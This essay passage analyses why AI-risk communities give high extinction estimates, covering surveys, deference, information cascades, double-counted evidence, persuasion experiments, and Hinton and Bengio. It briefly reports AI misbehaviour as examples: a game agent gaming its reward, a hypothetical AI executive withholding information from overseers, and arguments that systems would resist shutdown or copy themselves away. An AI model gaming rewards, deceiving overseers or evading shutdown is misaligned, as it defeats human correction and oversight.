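The organisers acknowledged that their respondents were self-selected and had probably already decided that these risks deserve attention. A reader of the results went further, complaining of an "echo chambre" effect. He said the organisers invite people partly because they hold a certain cluster of views, tell them to read memos by some of the cluster's most central members, poll them, and then announce that the leaders of the field agree. He associated these views with effective altruism, Constellation and Trajan House, an Oxford building that has housed several of the movement's organisations. He guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

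His main example was the danger that a small group of people might use AI to seize permanent power. Several widely read memos promoted this concern, and 43 of the 59 respondents said it deserved more resources, the strongest agreement in the survey. An organiser accepted the point about selection but doubted that the memos had much effect. The organisers highlighted some memos at the start but soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did less well. The organiser also thought many people had answered the survey before reading the memos, but lacked the full data to confirm it. Comparing early answers with late ones would be a reasonable test. Neither side offered evidence that the memos had changed anyone's estimate of existential risk.

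Another commenter named five groups that care about existential risk but don't fit the cluster well: the people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and the people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Somebody else pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms and don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and were unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

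These objections seriously weaken any claim that the field's leaders agree, but they don't show that 25% is too high. Including more academics and ethicists would probably have lowered the median, while including more people from MIRI and the pause campaign would have raised it.

### The same field in 2021, by employer

An older survey shows how much the choice of respondents matters. In May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. On the second question, one person answered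 2% and another 96%.

Bensinger broke down the answers to the second question by employer:

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |

Only five people said they worked at MIRI, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large: MIRI's median was nearly three times OpenAI's. The available evidence can't easily explain this, because staff at both organisations could read the same papers and see the same public systems, and OpenAI's researchers had a closer view of what new models could do. Selection and a shared framework explain it more easily. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had argued for years that alignment was extremely hard, and people who found that convincing had a reason to work there.

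Another survey from about the same time, of 75 people in much the same field, found a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Its question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents, which should have made the answers higher than those in Bensinger's survey. But only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and the form offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, a layout that Bensinger thought made low answers look normal. The respondents also estimated the risk if effective altruists, longtermists and rationalists put no further money or work into AI safety. The median for that question was 25%, so they evidently thought their community was making a large difference.

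Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster like the one in his first question above 10%. In his survey, 58% of the safety and strategy researchers from those organisations gave estimates above 10%, and he published the failed prediction with the results. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found in the XPT that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was.

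The 2021 and 2026 medians are similar, but the questions and respondents differed too much to say whether safety leaders have become more worried.

### Whom people defer to

Sam Clarke, who helped run the survey of 75 people, suspected that few of the people who state a date for AGI have worked it out for themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), he worried that people were treating each other's views as independent when those views all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Hearing the same dates repeated could then make the community far too sure of them. He suspected that conversations about p(doom) had the same problem.

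One of his readers described a case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him that AI would soon reach a certain threshold, and when he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had also heard it from smart people and traced it to Demis Hassabis, so the dozen opinions were really one. That opinion proved correct about a year later, when AI crossed the threshold.

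In October 2022 Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, and 91 people answered. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long report estimating when transformative AI might arrive. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of the rest. Giving more weight to first choices changed the order only slightly.

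The five most trusted people supplied perhaps three distinct views. Clarke and a colleague grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Karnofsky helped run the organisation where Cotra worked, and Christiano had advised it. Yudkowsky was in a second group and Kokotajlo in a third. One LessWrong reader remembered Cotra's date as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away, so respondents who deferred to different people could end up with dates decades apart.

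The survey was open to anyone who saw the announcement, and it didn't measure how much weight people gave to each name. Respondents may have exaggerated their independence. Clarke was surprised by how many named themselves, and thought some might have done so because it is cool to have your own view. A commenter replied that anonymity wouldn't prevent this, because people may not want to admit even to themselves that they defer to others. The reader who remembered Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates said those dates had influenced what felt like an independent view.

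Clarke asked only about dates, and people can take a date from Cotra but judge the danger for themselves. The summit survey suggests that many do something like this, because its respondents were close together on dates and far apart on risk. The agreement on dates is surprising because individual forecasters are so uncertain. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. If dozens of people that uncertain had each worked from separate evidence, their central estimates would probably have varied more. They may have been watching the same trends, using the same models or listening to the same people.

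### Information cascades

Deference can stop a group from using what its members know. Economists have studied this since the early 1990s and call it an information cascade.

Suppose 100 people decide in turn whether a technology is dangerous. Each has one private clue that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. The first two people say "dangerous". The third person's clue points to "safe", but two clues outweigh one, so the third sensibly says "dangerous" too. The fourth person knows that the third would have said this whatever their clue was, so the fourth is in the same position. From then on everyone says "dangerous", whatever their own clue.

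If the first two people disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. Each pair has a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong, so the group ends up in the wrong cascade one time in five. If all 100 had voted on their own clues without hearing anyone else, the majority would almost certainly have been right. Deferring is reasonable for each person because it improves their own chance of being right, but it makes the group more likely to be wrong.

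People talking about p(doom) state percentages, which reveal more than a yes or no, and they often explain their reasons. Rationalists also saw early the danger of mistaking deference for independent judgment, and developed a vocabulary for avoiding it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the distinction between independent impressions and all-things-considered views to a 2008 comment on Overcoming Bias. In it, Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for someone's opinion before they factored in the opinions of others. The idea saw little use until about 2017, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts applied it in several posts. The same entry records that Gregory Lewis separately distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered" around that time.

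The forum's usual advice is to keep both estimates, tell others your independent impression, and act on the all-things-considered view. In the example, all 100 people would announce their clues and then follow the majority. The summit's organisers didn't say which estimate they wanted, so the 59 answers are probably a mixture of both.

### Counting one argument three times

An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments, but not on the fact that they believe the conclusion. Two people with independent impressions may therefore have been persuaded by the same essay, and a third person who relies on both can easily count that essay's arguments twice.

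Bayes' rule lets you multiply the odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Arbital's tutorial *Bayes' rule* uses the example of waiting at an airport for a lift from either Betty or Andrew, who are equally likely to come. The car is blue, which is twice as likely if it's Andrew's. It was there before you, which is twice as likely if it's Betty's, and it honks, which is four times as likely if it's Betty's. The odds are 4 to 1 that it's Betty, or 80%. If the traveller beside you then said that the car honked, and you multiplied by four again, you would be 94% sure, but you would have counted the same honk twice.

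The same mistake is harder to notice with an argument about AI. Suppose you put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. You then read an argument that you think is five times more likely to hold up if the danger is real than if it isn't.

| Times you count the argument | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| 2 | 25 to 49 | 34% |
| 3 | 125 to 49 | 72% |

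If you put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and read an argument that multiplies the odds by five, a move to 9% is justified. If a friend who has read the same argument says she has become much more worried, and you treat her worry as new evidence, you reach 34%. If you count it again when you hear it from a podcast guest who got it from her, you reach 72%. Hardly anyone would knowingly count the same essay three times, but people may not recognise its argument in a colleague's number, a survey result or a general feeling that thoughtful people are frightened. Sceptics can make the same mistake. Someone who starts at 2% and counts an equally strong reassuring argument three times ends up below 0.02%.

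In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people tell one another how strong their evidence is, because their final opinions can mislead. In their example, you think a man called Jack is amazing and a friend thinks he is a bit less amazing. Her opinion should lower yours if she knows Jack well, but the same opinion should raise yours if she has barely met him and what little she saw was impressive.

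The remedy is hard to apply to AI risk. In the discussion of Clarke's post, one commenter argued that people often believe they are responding to technical reasons when they are deferring to the person who gives them. That person may also have left out counterarguments or never heard them. Another participant had trouble separating an independent impression from an all-things-considered view, because the two "bleed into each other over time".

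### Do the communities inflate their own estimates?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the Samotsvety team, centred a sceptical essay on this suspicion in January 2023. He distrusted very high estimates, such as 80%, without dismissing the risk. He argued that intelligent people had spent years looking for reasons to expect disaster, while no comparable group had put the same effort into looking for reasons not to. He also thought that consensus within the community could come from selection, because people who find the introductory arguments weak tend to leave.

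Filtering can have a large effect even if nobody defers to anyone or counts anything twice. Suppose there are ten independent arguments, five that each double the odds of catastrophe and five that each halve them. Someone who starts at 2% and hears all ten will stay at 2%. If they hear the five alarming ones and only one of the others, their odds will multiply by 16 and they will reach 25%, even if they judge every argument correctly.

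Selection also affects who takes part in the debate. Stefan Schubert, commenting on LessWrong, observed that people who expect AI to bring neither great benefits nor great harm find the subject less important and so participate less, which makes their views less visible. He also saw some "sleepwalk bias" in discussions of AI risk, a tendency to imagine that people won't react to a coming disaster. If he is right, this error would push many estimates up together. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that members don't seem to appreciate how qualitative the arguments are, or how dangerous that is when combined with selection.

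Zoe Cremer, writing in 2020 after five years' experience of effective altruism, noticed that members prefer to work with "value-aligned" people, although she could find no concise public definition of the term. Agreement makes a team quicker, but its members also share blind spots. In her account, members revere a few leaders for their intelligence and defer to them, and they hesitate to make deep criticisms in case this shows that they haven't understood. People who don't fit in leave or never join. Some members told her that they shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. A later critique, *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, argues that members use the phrase for someone who accepts a whole package of philosophical, political and methodological views, and rarely for someone who simply wants to do the most good.

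Cremer also described how this could affect a forecast. Members treat one another as peers, and they think it humble to give some weight to every peer's opinion, even an extreme one. If nine of your colleagues put a risk at 2% and the tenth puts it at 90%, the average is nearly 11%. Whether the tenth estimate should be included depends on the reasons for it, but a group that trusts its members by default will include it regardless, and may leave out an outside expert's estimate of 0.1%.

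She acknowledged that her evidence was mostly personal, but the surveys she cited showed unusual uniformity in ethics. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists leaned towards consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, compared with under a quarter of philosophers. That makes a shared framework plausible, but it doesn't show whether anyone's estimate of AI risk is too high.

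One reply to these criticisms is that members of the communities already know about the effects and try to correct for them. This is true to an unusual degree, since members wrote most of the criticism in this section, and few professions survey their own members about whom they defer to. But knowing that their sources are filtered doesn't tell them how far to adjust their estimates, which depends on whose opinions they count. In a forum discussion, *broad timelines*, someone who sees a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years says that deferring to other experts hardly lengthens that estimate. Clarke found that fewer people than he expected deferred to AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers, and he thought this was good because many respondents to those surveys seemed to hold inconsistent views. He may well be right, but a group that mainly defers to its own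 specialists can't use deference to discover a mistake that those specialists share.

Another reply is that deference is sensible because nobody can check everything. This seems right for a biologist or a fundraiser, but it is a weaker defence for the people they rely on. A commenter on *large epistemological concerns i should maybe have about ea* finds it hard to think independently about alignment "without feeling like a fool" and urges people to risk it anyway.

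The estimates range from 5% to 95%, which is the best evidence against the charge of conformity. There is also some evidence of social pressure to give lower estimates. One commenter on Bensinger's survey had twice caught himself giving unusually low probabilities for imminent transformative AI to people he thought would find high ones off-putting. He had also felt uneasy about answering 65% in an anonymous survey where he expected reputable effective altruists to say 10%. Bensinger suspected that such caution was common and made public estimates too low. Michael Aird, who kept a database of public estimates, replied that earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than Bensinger's, which is the opposite of what that theory predicts.

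The spread of estimates rules out strict conformity, but a shared influence could still have pushed them upwards. Nobody at the summit answered 1%, although plenty of forecasters and machine-learning researchers would have. If 1% sounds ignorant in a group, that could raise the group's average even when members feel free to give any answer above 5%.

Ordinary deference inside the group can't by itself explain why that average is so high. Suppose each of the 59 moved halfway towards the group's mean of 34%. The person at 5% would rise to about 20% and the one at 95% would fall to about 65%, but the mean would still be 34%. Deference would raise the mean only if people gave extra weight to the most worried members or counted the same arguments more than once. Either could have happened, but nobody has measured it. Selection is a simpler explanation, since the organisers invited people who worked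 on existential risk.

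## Whether hearing the arguments raises the estimate

Summit organisers can gather people who are already worried without changing anyone's mind. Rationalists and effective altruists also spend a lot of time explaining the danger to outsiders, and a few researchers have recorded how hearing the explanation affects people's estimates. If it raises them, exposure to the arguments is probably part of the reason that members of the communities give high estimates.

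### What 97 researchers made of the case

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences. The other five, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, were mostly senior people whose opinions about safety seemed particularly useful.

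Gates asked the interviewees what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In a talk about the interviews, Gates (2022) illustrated this with a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded a program for scoring points, and it learned to circle in one corner collecting bonuses instead of racing. The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Gates described an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and so leaves some information out of the one-page memo it gives its overseers.

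Of the 97 researchers, 55 accepted the argument about designers' intentions and 55, not all the same people, accepted the argument about shutdown. Both counts are generous because they include anyone who called the argument valid at any point in the conversation. At least 18 of the 55 counted as accepting the argument about intentions also called it invalid at some point.

The researchers who objected often said that engineers would solve the problem as a normal part of improving AI, or that tests would catch dangerous behaviour before release. Some pointed out that humans aren't aligned with one another either. Gates replied that most humans have little power, and that they are much more alike than AI systems need to be. Researchers objected to the argument about shutdown by saying that nobody would design a system's goals that way, or that people could physically stop the system. Gates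 answered that a system that reasoned as well as a person might anticipate this and copy itself elsewhere. Seventeen researchers thought misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large threats. Russia invaded Ukraine during the weeks of the interviews, which may have affected that comparison.

Of the 55 researchers who accepted the argument about intentions, 30 had never heard of AI alignment, so someone can find the argument convincing without previous contact with the people who developed it. Roughly half of those who hadn't heard of alignment accepted the argument, compared with just under two-thirds of those who had. But the researchers heard it from an advocate who often argued back, and some may have agreed out of politeness. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, but few people replied, which Gates says biased the sample towards friendly people.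 Gates asked whether the arguments were valid, and a researcher can agree that badly specified goals are dangerous while putting the chance of extinction at 0.1%.

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and got 82 replies. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The answers about beliefs don't show in which direction they had changed. About 45% of those who had accepted the argument about intentions reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of the rest may have accepted the argument later, and others may just have found the conversation interesting.

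Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looked for traits associated with accepting both arguments. The researchers who accepted them had more influential publications on average and tended to work at higher-ranked universities, so they were not generally inexperienced. Better researchers may be more likely to recognise a good argument. But several of the universities that Gates listed as having alignment researchers, including Stanford, Berkeley and Cambridge, are also among the highest-ranked, so people there had more chances to meet someone who took the danger seriously.

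### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Severin Field ran a larger survey during ERA, an AI fellowship in Cambridge, and reported it in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the fellowship.

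Respondents rated their knowledge of several technical terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and stay in operation. This is the standard argument's step about power. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% said they had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well.

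Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. These were the average ratings by occupation:

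| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

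The people least familiar with the safety terms were also the least concerned. For example, 41% of those who didn't know much about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who did. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

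That conclusion goes well beyond the data. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, so their concern could lead to familiarity. A safety fellowship could also produce both concern and familiarity, since fellows learn the vocabulary and spend months among people who take the danger seriously. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could claim that worry comes from not understanding machine learning.

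A handful of safety researchers could account for much of the pattern. Field's percentages imply that there were about eight of them, mostly from the fellowship. Suppose that, among everyone else, familiarity had nothing to do with concern. The difference between the safety researchers and the others would still produce a correlation of about

s(1 − s) × (gap in belief) × (gap in familiarity)

where s is the safety researchers' share of the sample and both gaps are in standard deviations. Their share was about 0.093. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they were about 1.5 standard deviations below everyone else. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which seems plausible for people who work on the subject, the correlation would be about 0.25 in size. The one Field found was 0.23.

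The result for scalable oversight is somewhat more robust. About 25 respondents knew the term well, and about four of them thought people could always turn AI off. If all eight safety researchers were in this group and none of them agreed, removing them would leave about four out of 17, or just under a quarter. That is still below 41%, but the evidence is very weak because it comes from only about four people.

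The table also counts against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the key argument. The statement about self-preservation is the closest to instrumental convergence, and safety researchers were hardly more likely than the other respondents to agree with it. Overall, 51% of respondents agreed, far more than knew the term, so many evidently had the idea without knowing the name for it. The two groups differed much more over whether people could still turn such a system off.

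### Five minutes of reading

Field also ran an experiment midway through the survey, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about dangers from technology: an excerpt by the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

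After reading, people agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned. Neither change was statistically significant, and Field reports no significant effect on the other beliefs. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the *Wired* article got similar responses.

The experiment is a weak test of whether arguments matter, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. It could have detected a large effect but would probably have missed a modest one. Five minutes is also too short to learn a field. Still, the randomized comparison is the part of the study best able to show that exposure causes concern, and it did not show that it does.

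Some readers rejected the texts for their own reasons. One wrote that trends can't predict the future, and that if they could, he would be "a very rich man investing in the stock market". He may be wrong about how useful trends are for prediction, but he understood the argument well enough to attack it, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for his doubts.

### An evening at Harvard

A much bigger change followed a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

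In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares were able to match answers from before and after the event for 89 of about 180 attendees. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

The jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 attendees, 54 didn't change their answer.

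Those who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

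Nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512. The fall among self-described experts is far less certain, because it comes from two people, who would both move down by chance one time in four. The experts might have known better counterarguments, as Kestin and Soares suggest, or they might have heard the case years earlier and learned nothing new.

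Before the event, familiarity did not predict people's estimates. This agrees with ESPAI, in which researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, but conflicts with Field's result. After the event, the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates.

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the arguments. After listening to Soares for an hour, people may feel they are expected to give a higher answer, though the poll was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend an event that Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised with the book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". People were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone who expected governments to step in could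 answer 70% and have a much lower p(doom). Kestin and Soares did not repeat the poll weeks later, so the rise may have faded quickly.

### Learning or adopting assumptions

Even if a better experiment confirmed that hearing the case for AI catastrophe raises people's estimates, it would not show whether the higher estimates were more accurate. Sceptics would say that the communities had spread their assumptions, while people who believe in the danger would say that participants had learned sound reasons for concern. Influence from a community can improve an estimate, as when a smoker raises their estimate of their own cancer risk after talking to a doctor.

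Soares opened by asking his audience to imagine mad scientists who breed incredibly intelligent razor crabs and plan to give them control of robots, factories and weapons, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). The comparison makes it easy to see why people should worry before the crabs are in charge, but it also presents AI as an animal with its own drives. A listener who accepts it has moved from the tool view to the agent view without seeing any evidence about how AI systems behave. The listener's new view is still more accurate if advanced AI really will resemble a new species more than a new appliance.

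Both explanations predict that newcomers will change their estimates most and that people who know the arguments well will hardly change theirs. Both also fit the forecasting tournaments, where months of debate barely narrowed the gap, since the participants might have been stubborn or might already have had good reasons for their views. A randomised trial would not show which explanation is right, but researchers could learn a little more by giving some readers a version of the argument with a serious flaw. If the flawed version persuaded readers as much as the sound one, their agreement would be poor evidence that the argument was good.

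How advocates choose their material also matters. In a pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and a colleague asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductory texts. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and tended not to like essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that effective altruists admire. Their favourite was a series of posts that, a commenter noted, barely mentions alignment. Another commenter suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas and letting people work towards the alarming ones. A third objected that the community should choose arguments because they are true rather than convincing.

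A listener who goes from 50% to 62% after a talk has multiplied their odds by about 1.6. By Bayes' rule, that is justified if they were 1.6 times as likely to hear such a convincing talk if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the speaker tried ten versions and kept the one audiences liked best, the talk might be almost as convincing even if the danger isn't real, in which case the listener should hardly change their estimate.

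The listener therefore has to judge the arguments on their merits. The philosopher Herman Cappelen and colleagues propose doing this with "survival stories", ways that humanity might escape destruction by AI. For example, progress might stall, people might ban the research, or developers might align their systems. If there were four such stories and each had an 80% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) praises the approach but warns that it will overestimate the danger if it leaves out a story. One possible omission is a world with many different superhuman AI systems. Adding a fifth story with the same chance of failing would lower the estimate to 33%.

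Later events can help people judge some steps in the arguments. In 2022, Gates admitted that existing systems showed no sign of resisting shutdown to protect their goals, so anyone who accepted the argument that future systems would do so was relying on theory. The incidents that Christiano cited in September 2026 count somewhat in favour of the people who accepted it early, but they don't show that systems would succeed in resisting. If developers keep catching and correcting dangerous behaviour as systems become more capable, the case will grow stronger for the researchers who told Gates that testing would be enough.

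## People whose estimates do not match their surroundings

Several well-known people don't fit the pattern we would expect if high estimates of catastrophic risk came mainly from the rationalists and effective altruists. Members of those communities would then give high numbers and other AI researchers low ones, as many do. The table below counts 10% or more as high and groups people by the community they belonged to when they formed their views.

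| | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the communities | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo | Robin Hanson, Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope, the founders of Mechanize |
| Outside them | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Yann LeCun |

The top right and bottom left cells contain the people whose estimates do not match their surroundings. The sorting is rough because these people were not all estimating the same event. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that definitions and time horizons vary, and it groups people by whether they think anyone can control AI from outside.

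### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton worked on neural networks for about fifty years, mostly at the University of Toronto, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He had long objected to autonomous weapons but told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" (*Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*).

Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, recounts a conversation in which Geoffrey Hinton told Bostrom that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. Hinton was gloomy even then, but about governments using AI to terrorise people. Meeting Bostrom evidently didn't persuade him that machines would take over any time soon.

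Hinton gives two reasons for changing his mind, both from his time at Google. One was PaLM, a Google language model that shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. The other was his own attempt to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power. In an interview answer recorded in nbaradar's notes, *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that during this work he began to realise how great an advantage digital models have. Thousands of machines can run exact copies of one digital network, so each copy can learn from different data and share what it learned by sharing the changes to its internal values. People can't copy the connections in their brains, so they have to explain things to each other in sentences.

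Hinton found this evidence at work and didn't need LessWrong to understand it. But it bears mainly on how capable machines could become, and little on what they would do. He told The Spectator that if digital intelligence is a much better form of intelligence, "it'll replace us", which skips the step about goals and power that the communities had spent years developing. In a podcast transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), he says other people recognised the danger twenty years earlier and he was slow to see it. So he may have supplied the new evidence himself and taken the rest of the argument from people who had made it long before.

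### More than 50%, or 10% to 20%

Hinton was reluctant at first to give a number. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a LessWrong post.

By 2024 he had given two estimates of the risk. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his independent impression that the risk is "more than 50 percent". In the same remarks he explained that he doesn't usually say this because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10% to 20%, his all-things-considered view, seemed plausible once he took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

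This is a lot of deference. If he took an ordinary weighted average starting from 50%, he would have to give other people at least 60% of the weight to get down to 20%, and at least 80% to reach 10%, even if they all put the risk at zero. Averaging on the log-odds scale would require less deference. His own odds of 1 to 1 and a friend's 3%, or about 1 to 32, average to roughly 1 to 5.7 on that scale, which is 15%. He almost certainly did neither calculation, since he calls the range "just gut", but either way his acquaintances' views lowered his estimate considerably.

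Deference lowered Hinton's estimate because he knows many machine-learning researchers who aren't very frightened. Critics of the communities usually worry that it raises estimates. Hinton describes LeCun as a friend and places his own estimate somewhere between LeCun's and Yudkowsky's. A safety researcher in Berkeley who also deferred to friends would be deferring to different people, and might well end up with a higher estimate.

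Journalists mostly quote Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, which already takes LeCun's much lower estimate into account. A reader who averages the two therefore counts LeCun's opinion twice.

He has since kept to the lower range. In September 2026 he told NDTV that the risk was 10% to 20% and again called this a gut feeling, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction, potentially within a decade, was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that assuming 1% would be very foolish. The newsletter Keen On quotes him as saying the number "means nobody's got a clue what's going to happen".

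Hinton has also explained that he gives a number because he wants people to hear that the danger is serious. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes an October 2026 interview in which he compares the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. His range is therefore a poor guide to whether he is more worried than someone who says 25%.

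### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio, who founded the Montreal research institute Mila, heard the argument from his student David Krueger long before accepting it. Krueger learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and thought it might lead to superintelligence within a few decades. He told Canadian parliamentarians that he was already worried about extinction when he went to study under Bengio. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody was really thinking about it.

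In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, Bengio says he supervised Krueger's master's degree and didn't pay much attention to this concern. He assumed that dangerous AI was very far off and that people would enjoy AI's benefits first.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio recalls evaluating a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argues that people could lose control of machines that pursue badly specified goals. Bengio understood the argument but still thought AI research was on a good path. Russell is a mainstream academic, but Open Philanthropy had helped fund his research centre, so Bengio's exposure to the argument through him still had some connection to effective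 altruism.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes. He found some, but within a month or two its command of language had made a stronger impression on him than its errors. For over two years he had been working on a method that he hoped would give neural networks deliberate reasoning, which he thought they still lacked. GPT-4 then improved on reasoning, apparently without any new design principle. He now thought, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would take 5 to 20 years, where he had previously expected decades to centuries.

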